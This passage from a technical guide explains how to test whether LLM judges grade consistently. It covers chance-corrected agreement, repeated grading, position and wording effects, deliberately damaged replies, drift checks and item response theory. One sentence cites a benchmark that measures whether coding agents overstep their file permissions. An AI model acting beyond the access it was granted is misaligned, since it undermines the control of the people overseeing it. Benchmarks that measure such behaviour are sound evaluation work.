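Kappa can make a judge look bad because failures are rare in the test set. Suppose a judge fails 90% of bad replies and passes 95% of good ones, and the human labels are correct.

| Share of replies that are bad | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 | 95% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 66.8% | 0.82 | 82% |
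| 5% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 0.61 | 49% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 0.25 | 15% |

The judge's ability to tell good replies from bad is the same throughout, yet kappa falls from 0.85 to 0.25 while raw agreement rises slightly. A team that tested the judge on a balanced set and then on live replies could easily think the judge had gotten worse. But the low kappa does reflect a real problem for an analyst who has to read the flagged replies, because 85% of the flags are false alarms when 1% of replies are bad.

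*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI systems that extract legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of the form of summaries, although 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and all of them were within one point. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their permissions, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human labels for violations involving file reading but about zero for two rarer kinds. Both studies attribute the low values to the "kappa paradox", which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. But a judge that missed every rare violation would also have a kappa near zero, so the team has to check how many of the violations the judge caught.

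Other chance-corrected coefficients also depend on how common failures are. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four AI systems that searched company filings for one kind of clause. Changing the rule for which documents counted made the clause somewhat more common. Kappa then rose for all six pairs of systems, while Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient, fell for all six.

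Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the judge's accuracy on good and on bad responses instead. The result is 92.5% in every row of the table. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a safety rule:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 76% | 57% |
| Acceptable responses passed | 85% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
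| Kappa, calculated from their counts | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Precision of flags | 32% | 41% |

Judge B has a higher kappa, but judge A is better for comparing systems because it preserves 61% of the true difference between them, compared with 49% for judge B. Judge B may still be better for a team that has to read every flagged response. Balanced accuracy is also unreliable when the test set has too few bad responses. If there are only ten and the judge catches nine, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

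### Unreliable on one reply, useful for a ranking

A judge that grades single replies poorly can still identify the better of two systems, because random errors average out over many replies and a bias that affects both systems equally cancels in the comparison.

*Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* makes this case. Mishler wrote it for TensorZero, which makes software for developing AI applications and so has an interest in the conclusion. The experiment covered five tasks, each with 25 versions of an agent and 50 attempts per version. A language model created the evaluators using training examples. The table shows how strongly their scores correlated with the true results, first for separate attempts by the same version and then for the averages of the 25 versions. The last column gives the share of version pairs in which the evaluator gave the better version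 the higher average score.

| Task | Correlation, single attempts | Correlation, averages | Better version identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Extracting names from text | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Extracting data from contracts | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

Averages were more informative on every task, but an evaluator that picks the better version 64% of the time is only modestly better than a coin toss. The versions used different models and prompts, so many pairs probably differed more than two drafts of one support prompt would. Software computed the true results for all five tasks, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to subjective qualities.

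Mishler also states that the argument assumes the judge's errors do not favour the worse system by enough to cancel its true disadvantage, the test questions resemble those the system will get in use, and the attempts do not depend strongly on one another.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested the idea with human preferences. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of responses from nine systems on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. For the 23 pairs of systems where human voters had a statistically clear preference, the last column below shows how many of each judge's own clear conclusions matched the voters' preferences.

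| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Rank correlation with voters | Clear conclusions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

A team that required a kappa of 0.6 would have rejected all five judges, including two that almost always agreed with the voters about which system was better. Those two needed only 25 comparisons to reproduce the voters' preference reliably for 22 of the 23 pairs of systems, while eight pairs required at least 50 human votes. Their kappas were low partly because of the reference labels. Each comparison had only one user's vote, and Han and Kim excluded tied votes but let the judges declare ties, so every tie they declared counted as a disagreement.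 A low kappa can also be a fair warning, as it was for GPT-6 Luna. The team could not have determined from kappa alone whether to trust Luna's rankings, but comparing them with human preferences between systems settled the question.

*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, shows how finely a judge can rank systems. Rerunning its judge changed the average grades very little compared with the spread across its 39 models, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.78 in summarisation. But adjacent models in that range are on average only 0.008 apart, slightly less than the narrowest of the judge's 95% intervals (0.009).

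The choice of questions adds uncertainty. In summarisation, 18.4% of neighbouring models had intervals that did not overlap. In question answering the figure was 5.3%, and the top model could not be distinguished from 15 others. A public office can still use this result to choose among the 16 by cost or energy use without a demonstrable loss of quality.

When three different models graded the same outputs for *MÖVE*, their grades varied two to four times as much as one judge's repeated grades. The three also ordered the outputs differently, so they differed in more than strictness. This comparison covered only individual outputs and does not show how much the ranking of the 39 models would change with a different judge.

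### When pessimism is warranted

Distrust of an AI judge is justified when the systems it compares are close in quality. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared a judge's ranking of 25 customer-service agents with a ranking from a largely automatic check of whether each agent completed its tasks, and found a correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by 10 points or more, the judge ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. When they differed by less, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time (95% interval 12% to 50%). These close pairs made up 55% of all pairs in the top half of the ranking, where a team is most likely to be choosing. The success rates are also uncertain, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the check.

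Pessimism is also justified when a decision depends on a single grade. An evaluator like the one for Wordle can help choose between two agents, but if a company used it to approve each reply before sending, it would block many good replies and let through many bad ones.

Finally, a judge may be grading the wrong quality. Bodhwani and colleagues had one judge rate how satisfied the customer would be, without showing it the task or the agent's actions. Its ratings distinguished completed tasks from failed ones no better than guessing. A judge that saw the full record and graded whether the problem was solved did clearly better. Checking the satisfaction judge against people's satisfaction ratings would not have exposed the problem, because in a sample that three people rated, the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfactory, nearly the same as the 57.3% across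 all the conversations.

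## How to test a judge for inconsistency

The support team can check for most of these problems before it decides on the new prompt. The checks that take the least work come first, because a failed check often leads a team to rewrite its rubric, and any human grades collected under the old rubric would then be out of date.

### Record the set-up

For every grade, the team should save the complete request and response, the date, the temperature and other settings, and the model's name. A dated model name is better than a general one because the provider can redirect a general name to a newer model. Without this record, the team can't explain the results of later tests.

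Zhu and Zhang distinguish three levels of certainty about which judge produced a grade. At the lowest level, the team knows only the model's name. At the middle level, it knows the dated version, which fixes the model itself, but the provider can still change the servers and software that run it. At the highest level, the team runs the model on its own hardware and records the exact model file, software and type of machine. It still has to measure repeatability, because the dedicated server Zhu and Zhang tested became less consistent under load.

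Some providers return an identifier for their server configuration, but checking it is a poor substitute for grading the same work again. OpenAI returned 19 different identifiers during one day of Zhu and Zhang's tests. Rankings with the same identifier agreed 85.4% of the time, while rankings with different identifiers agreed 88.4% of the time.

Settings can also fail without warning. One model exceeded its length limit 39-fold. In Zhu and Zhang's first attempt at a repeat test, a setting never reached the provider, so none of the 100 responses was usable. A few trial requests would reveal such problems.

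### Regrade a sample

The team picks perhaps 50 replies from across the range of grades and has the judge grade each one five times, with its usual settings and caching off. The team then computes the standard deviation of the five grades for each reply. The square root of the average variance is the judge's overall noise.

Both figures matter because two judges with the same overall noise can have different problems. If 45 replies each get the same grade every time and the other five alternate between 2 and 5, the overall noise is about 0.47 points. It is also 0.47 points if the grades vary by that much on every reply. A team with the first judge should read the five replies and look for what the rubric leaves open, while a team with the second needs to average more grades or find a steadier judge.

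Five gradings give only a rough estimate of how consistently a judge grades any one reply. If a pass-or-fail judge returns the less common verdict on a reply 20% of the time, five gradings will all agree in 33% of cases, and ten gradings will all agree in 11%.

The sample should come from the team's own material, because a judge's consistency can depend on what it grades. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's alpha between runs fell from 0.988 on MT-Bench to 0.915 on the harder JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at about 0.98.

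Regrading can't detect an error that the judge repeats every time. A judge can also reach the same verdict for different reasons each time, as *The Stability Trap* (2026) found when auditing whether responses followed instructions. The team should read several of the judge's explanations for the same reply. If the judge passes it once for its tone and once for its completeness, a small change to the reply could reverse the verdict.

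### Compare a system with itself

Software teams call it an A/A test when they compare the old prompt with itself. Any gap in the average grade then comes from something other than better replies.

If regrading one reply gives grades with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average over 200 replies has a standard deviation of 0.6/√200, or 0.042. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.042, or 0.06. If the judge graded the old prompt's replies twice, the two averages would differ by 0.10 or more about one time in ten. The new prompt's gain of 0.10 could therefore be noise.

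That calculation covers only variation in the judge's grades, because the judge grades the same stored replies twice. The team should also use the old prompt to generate new replies to the same 200 questions, so that the test includes variation in the replies. If reply quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points on each question, the standard deviation of the gap rises to √(2 × (0.6² + 0.5²)/200), or about 0.08. By keeping the two tests separate, the team can see whether to collect more grades or more replies.

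A single small gap between the two runs' average grades doesn't show that the noise is small, since it could be luck. A better estimate of the noise in that gap is the standard deviation of the 200 differences between first and second grades (about 0.85 here) divided by √200. With 200 replies, this estimate is accurate to within about 10%. If the actual gap is far larger than this estimate, something that affects every reply, such as the judge model, changed between the runs. Grading both prompts' replies in one session and in random order protects the comparison between prompts from such changes.

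The test also works for direct comparisons. Two batches of replies generated from the same prompt should each win about half the time, or between 43% and 57% of 200 pairs without ties. A result outside that range suggests that the judge favours replies in one position and that one batch appeared there more often than the other.

An A/A test can't detect a bias that affects both sides equally. For example, a judge that rewards long replies will show no gap, because both sets of replies come from the old prompt and are about the same length.

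### Change the order and the wording

For a judge that compares two replies, the team runs every pair in both orders and computes two numbers. The first is how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%. The second is how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped, minus how often it changes when the team repeats the same order. The first number would be zero for a judge that favours whichever reply comes first on half of the pairs and whichever comes second on the other half, even though every verdict depended on order.

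Results for a similar judge or a public test set can't replace testing the judge itself on the kind of work it will grade. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, unlike Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 7.7% of pairs from MT-Bench but 25.3% from JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

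Labels can have the same effect as order. Zhu and Zhang had a judge answer A or B to predict whether a solution would turn out correct, then swapped the meanings of the letters. The estimated probabilities changed by a median of only 0.023, but the ranking of four solutions tended to reverse (median rank correlation −0.63). The solutions were nearly tied, so a slight preference for one letter was enough to reorder them.

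To test the rubric, the team writes at least four versions of it that colleagues agree mean the same, and has the judge grade the same replies under each. The team then compares the average grades across versions and, more importantly, the gap in grades between the two prompts. The variance of the averages, minus the part due to noise, estimates the shared error from wording. Four versions give only a rough estimate. If their averages have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.06 to 0.37.

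Liao and colleagues found that judges usually apply a rule more leniently when it is part of a long list, so a long rubric needs one more check. The team can have the judge check a few important rules separately and see whether the verdicts match those from the full rubric.

### Damage replies on purpose

A judge could pass every test so far by giving every reply a 4, so the team also has to confirm that grades fall when replies get worse.

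A team can take 50 good replies and make several damaged copies of each: one with a wrong delivery date, one with no date, one that stops halfway and one with a dismissive tone. It also makes copies with harmless changes, such as a different order number. For each kind of damage, the team computes the average fall in grade and compares it with the average change after harmless edits. If the noise in each grade is 0.6 points, the average fall over 50 replies has a standard error of 0.12, so a fall of one point would be clear but a fall of 0.2 could be noise.

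Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a test needs both harmless and damaging edits, because a judge that never changes its verdict would pass with only harmless edits, and one that reacts to any change would pass with only damaging ones. They had seven judges decide whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Human annotators determined whether each edit should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have reversed it.

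The 31.9% depends partly on where Chen and colleagues set the pass mark. They asked for a score and chose marks that kept at least 90% of verdicts stable under harmless edits. Other marks might catch more real changes but also more harmless ones. Many of the real changes altered only a word or two, so a missing delivery date may be easier to notice.

Some kinds of damage were harder to detect than others. All seven judges noticed more often when a claim was broadened, for example from one river basin to every river basin, than when it was made more certain, for example by removing the word "may". The average difference was 12.1 points. Zhu and Zhang similarly found that when they planted arithmetic errors, their judge's scores depended on the type of error and not on its size. A team should therefore report results for each kind of damage separately.

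Judges are much better at noticing severe damage. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that five judges preferred a complete response to a shortened copy 88% to 100% of the time. But most also preferred responses with headings and lists to plain prose, and three favoured longer versions. By contrast, Norman and colleagues had found almost no correlation between length and verdict across 21 judges. The studies used different responses and measures, but deliberate edits may also reveal a bias that is hard to see in ordinary pairs, where length varies along with many other qualities.

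A test with planted faults covers only the faults the team thinks of. Planted faults also tend to be more obvious than the ones in real replies.

### Collect blind human grades

People then grade a random sample of replies from both prompts without seeing the judge's grades, each other's grades or which prompt produced each reply. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* warns that a judge built on one expert's labels will inherit that person's biases. Three experts is a better minimum than two, because the third can settle a disagreement between the others.

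According to the same guide, 30 labels from a domain expert are worth more than 300 from non-experts. Thirty labels can expose a badly written rubric, but they are too few to measure the judge's error rate precisely. If the judge matches 27 of them, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

The team measures raw and chance-corrected agreement between each pair of people, and between the judge and each person. It also counts the good replies the judge fails and the bad ones it passes. The team can use the same grades to run the alternative annotator test and to correct the average score. If each person regrades some replies a few weeks later, the team can separate human noise from real differences of opinion.

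A judge may agree closely with human grades for the wrong reason, such as response length. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features of responses, ignoring meaning, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. On RewardBench, the shorter response was the correct one in 59.7% of pairs. The team can run the same check on its human grades by testing how well length alone predicts them. A strong link doesn't make the grades wrong, since people may have good reasons to prefer short replies, but it means a judge could match them using length alone.

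If only 1% of replies are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain about two bad ones, so the team has to search for more to learn how often the judge misses them.

### Regrade a fixed set on a schedule

The team keeps a set of replies from across the quality range and has the judge regrade them every week and whenever the judge model or rubric changes. It should compute the change in average grade separately for poor, middling and good replies, because a judge that starts grading poor replies lower and good ones higher may leave the overall average unchanged.

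The baseline should include runs from several days. Zhu and Zhang repeated their ranking test on five days, and the median agreement between runs ranged from 78.0% on the least consistent day to 82.5% on the most consistent. Nothing they had recorded would have identified the least consistent day in advance.

If the baseline averages five gradings of each of 200 replies and the team grades each reply once in later checks, the measured change in the average grade has a standard error of 0.046 points. An alarm set at two standard errors would go off by chance two or three times a year, so the team should regrade the set before investigating. A fixed set also can't detect a bias towards a new style of reply, so the team should add recent replies and grade old and new ones together for a while.

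### Divide the error into parts

The results of these tests show how uncertain an average grade is and which extra gradings would help most. For n items, k grades per item and m rubric wordings:

variance of the average = item variance/n + noise variance/(nk) + shared variance/m

The team estimates noise variance by regrading and shared variance by rewording. Item variance measures how much the replies differ in quality. To estimate it, the team takes the variance of the replies' average grades in the regraded sample and subtracts the noise variance that remains in those averages. Each reply needs at least two grades, because with only one the team can't separate item variance from noise.

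Suppose the standard deviations are 0.8 for items, 0.6 for noise and 0.1 for shared error. The actual values will depend on the judge and the task.

| Design | Gradings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 replies, one grade each | 200 | 0.122 |
| 200 replies, five grades each, one wording | 1,000 | 0.116 |
| 2,000 replies, one grade each, one wording | 2,000 | 0.102 |
| 200 replies, four grades each, spread over four wordings | 800 | 0.078 |

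In the first design, wording accounts for two thirds of the variance. With a single wording, adding replies or repeating grades cannot bring the standard error below 0.10. Using four wordings can, and it takes fewer gradings than either of the larger single-wording designs.

The formula assumes that a wording moves every grade by the same amount. If a wording also raises the grades of some replies and lowers those of others, repeated grading under that wording won't average out the difference. This is another reason to spread the grades over several wordings.

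Part of the shared error cancels when the team compares two prompts, because a judge's general strictness affects both. Suppose the gap between the prompts varies by just 0.04 points from one wording to another, and the two replies to a question differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the gain is then:

√(0.5²/200 + 2 × 0.6²/200 + 0.04²) = 0.080

With four grades per reply spread over four wordings, the standard error falls to 0.050. If the gain of 0.10 held up, it would then be two standard errors from zero instead of 1.2. The calculation leaves out any bias that all the wordings share.

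### Preference cycles and prediction sets

To look for preference cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A), the team takes several systems' responses to the same question and has the judge compare every pair. This test needs no human grades.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, ran the test with four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on eight systems' summaries of 30 articles. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries were cycles, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one. The share of articles is higher because each article's eight summaries form 56 groups of three. Even if only 0.8% of groups were cycles and they fell at random, about 36% of articles would contain at least one.

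Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by discarding as few conflicting verdicts as possible. On coherence, this matched the human ranking better than counting wins did for only one of the four judges. Cycles are therefore more useful for finding items that deserve a closer look than for correcting rankings. Their absence proves little, since a judge that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle.

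A prediction set is a list of grades that contains the human grade a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. In one common version, the team uses a calibration set of human-graded replies to find a cutoff that the judge's probability for the human grade meets in 90% of cases. For a new reply, the set contains every grade whose probability meets the cutoff. A wide set suggests that the judge's grade for that reply is unreliable. The 90% is an average over replies similar to those in the calibration set, so it isn't guaranteed for each reply or for a new kind of reply.

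On a scale of 1 to 5, Gupta and Kumar's sets contained an average of about 3.0 grades for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and consistency. Sets that average 4.9 of the five possible grades give a team almost no information. People gave most of the summaries in this collection the top grade for consistency, so always listing 4 and 5 would probably have worked better than using the judges.

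The quality being graded mattered more than the choice of judge. When one judge's set for a summary was wide, another judge's tended to be wide too (correlations of 0.32 to 0.38), which suggests that some summaries are hard for every judge to grade. But the sets were meant to capture the rounded average of three people's grades, so they don't show where people reasonably disagreed.

### Item response theory

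Examiners use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, by Choi, Park and colleagues, uses it to separate the quality of a response from the behaviour of the judge. The probability that a response gets grade k or higher is:

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

θ is the quality of the response, and it stays the same under every wording of the rubric. Each wording has its own thresholds, b_k, and its own a, which measures how sharply the judge separates better responses from worse ones. For example, a response with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of a 4 or higher if a is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. Under a stricter wording with a threshold of 1.5, the chance is 27%. The model attributes this difference to the wording because θ hasn't changed.

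Choi and colleagues tested seven judges under the original instructions and under versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They required the spread in estimated quality among responses with the same grade to vary by no more than 10% between wordings. They also required at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality to reflect real differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates. Only 15 of 98 combinations of judge and text criterion met both requirements, and six of those involved GPT-4o. No judge met both on any image task.

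The 10% limit is strict for an estimate based on four wordings, so some sound judges may have failed by chance. Results on the other requirement depend partly on the rating scale as well as the judge. All seven judges did badly on it when grading whether a conversational reply was understandable, a yes-or-no criterion that gives the model little information about each response.

The method is useful mainly because it suggests a remedy. More detailed instructions usually made a judge's grades vary less across wordings, and asking for step-by-step reasoning often helped further. When judges graded the naturalness of a reply, the two changes together cut GPT-4o's variation between wordings from 28% to 1% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 11% to 47%, so a team has to test the remedy on its own judge. Moving from three grades to five raised the share of variation in naturalness grades that came from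 real differences from 57–87% to 91–95%. Using seven grades didn't consistently raise it further.

"Quality" in this model means whatever a judge's grades have in common across wordings. If the judge always rewards length, length will count as quality. Choi and colleagues therefore then compare the estimates with human grades. Every judge's estimates of summary coherence rose with the human grades. On one image task, some judges' estimates levelled off or fell as human grades rose, which suggests that those judges were grading something other than what the humans graded.

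### Published protocols

Norman and colleagues give the shortest protocol. They ask a team to report chance-corrected agreement, measure position bias using both orders, run the judge at least three times at temperature 0 without caching, and use at least two test sets, one for preferences and one for correctness. If alpha between runs is above 0.95, the team must also confirm that neither position wins 60% or more of the time.

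This would catch Qwen3 8B, the repeatable but biased judge. However, the 60% limit is lenient, because a team that always put the new reply first could gain almost 10 points from position alone. The protocol also doesn't cover rewording, damaged responses or drift. A judge that passes at temperature 0 may be much noisier at the temperature the team uses.

Zhu and Zhang required 99% repeatability, but none of the commercial services they tested could reach it. They now recommend measuring the judge's noise in a small pilot, then simulating the proposed test before setting its pass mark. The pass mark should let a healthy judge pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%. A pilot of about a thousand requests, 2% of their total, would have shown that the 99% requirement was too high.

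The support team could apply this to its drift check. If it compares two single runs over 200 replies, the change in the average has a standard deviation of 0.06.

| Largest change allowed | Unchanged judge passes | Judge that shifted by 0.10 passes | Judge that shifted by 0.20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 50% | 5% |

A limit of 0.10 meets both requirements for a shift of 0.20 points. Neither limit works for a shift of 0.10, so a team that cares about gains of that size needs a larger fixed set or more grades per reply.

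In October 2026, Google recommended grading the same work repeatedly, measuring the judge's agreement with experts after correcting for chance, and using several judges (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). Large differences between repeated grades suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Using a separate judge for each criterion should keep polished writing from raising the grade for accuracy. Growing disagreement between two models can reveal a problem before people review the grades.

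The last suggestion works only if the models make different mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But two accurate judges will also agree, because both are right, so a team should use human-graded replies to check whether the judges make the same errors.

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes evaluating the judge and the system together. The underlying study, by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fits one statistical model to human and judge grades. For the support team, a simple version would be:

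grade tendency = baseline + judge effect + new-prompt effect + (judge × new-prompt effect) + length effect

The judge effect shows whether the judge is stricter than people, which matters when grades are compared with a fixed threshold. The combined effect of judge and new prompt shows whether the judge favours the new prompt more than people do, which matters when deciding whether to ship it. The team would add a combined effect of judge and length to test whether the judge rewards length more than people do. The model estimates a range for each effect, so the team can also see when it has too few human grades to estimate an effect precisely.

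Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data with biases they built in, so their results show how the analysis works but not how often real judges have these biases. The statistical model can detect only the effects a team includes in it. If nobody adds a term for formatting, the judge's preference for bulleted lists may appear as a preference for the new prompt.

### From results to next steps

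Several causes can produce the same result, so the table lists the most likely one to check first.

| Test result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A few replies get very different grades when regraded | The rubric allows several readings, or the replies are borderline | Grade them under each explicit reading |
| Most replies vary when regraded | Judge noise | Average several grades or try a steadier judge |
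| A system differs from itself by more than noise allows | The judge or its settings changed between runs | Check the record, then regrade both runs together |
| The verdict changes when the replies swap places | Position bias or a near-tie | Use both orders and count a split verdict as a tie |
| Grades are steady on a rerun but change with the wording | Shared error from the rubric | Spread grades over several wordings |
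| Grades stay the same after serious damage | The judge misses that fault | Check it with code, add a reference answer or grade it separately |
| Grades fall after harmless edits | The judge reacts to surface features | Find the feature and revise the rubric or replace the judge |
| People agree with each other but not with the judge | Judge bias, or a different reading of the rubric | Read the disagreements, then revise the rubric or correct the average |
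| People disagree with each other | Indeterminacy or careless grading | Have them regrade some replies and mark every reasonable grade |
| The fixed set's average shifts | Judge drift | Regrade old results before comparing them with new ones |
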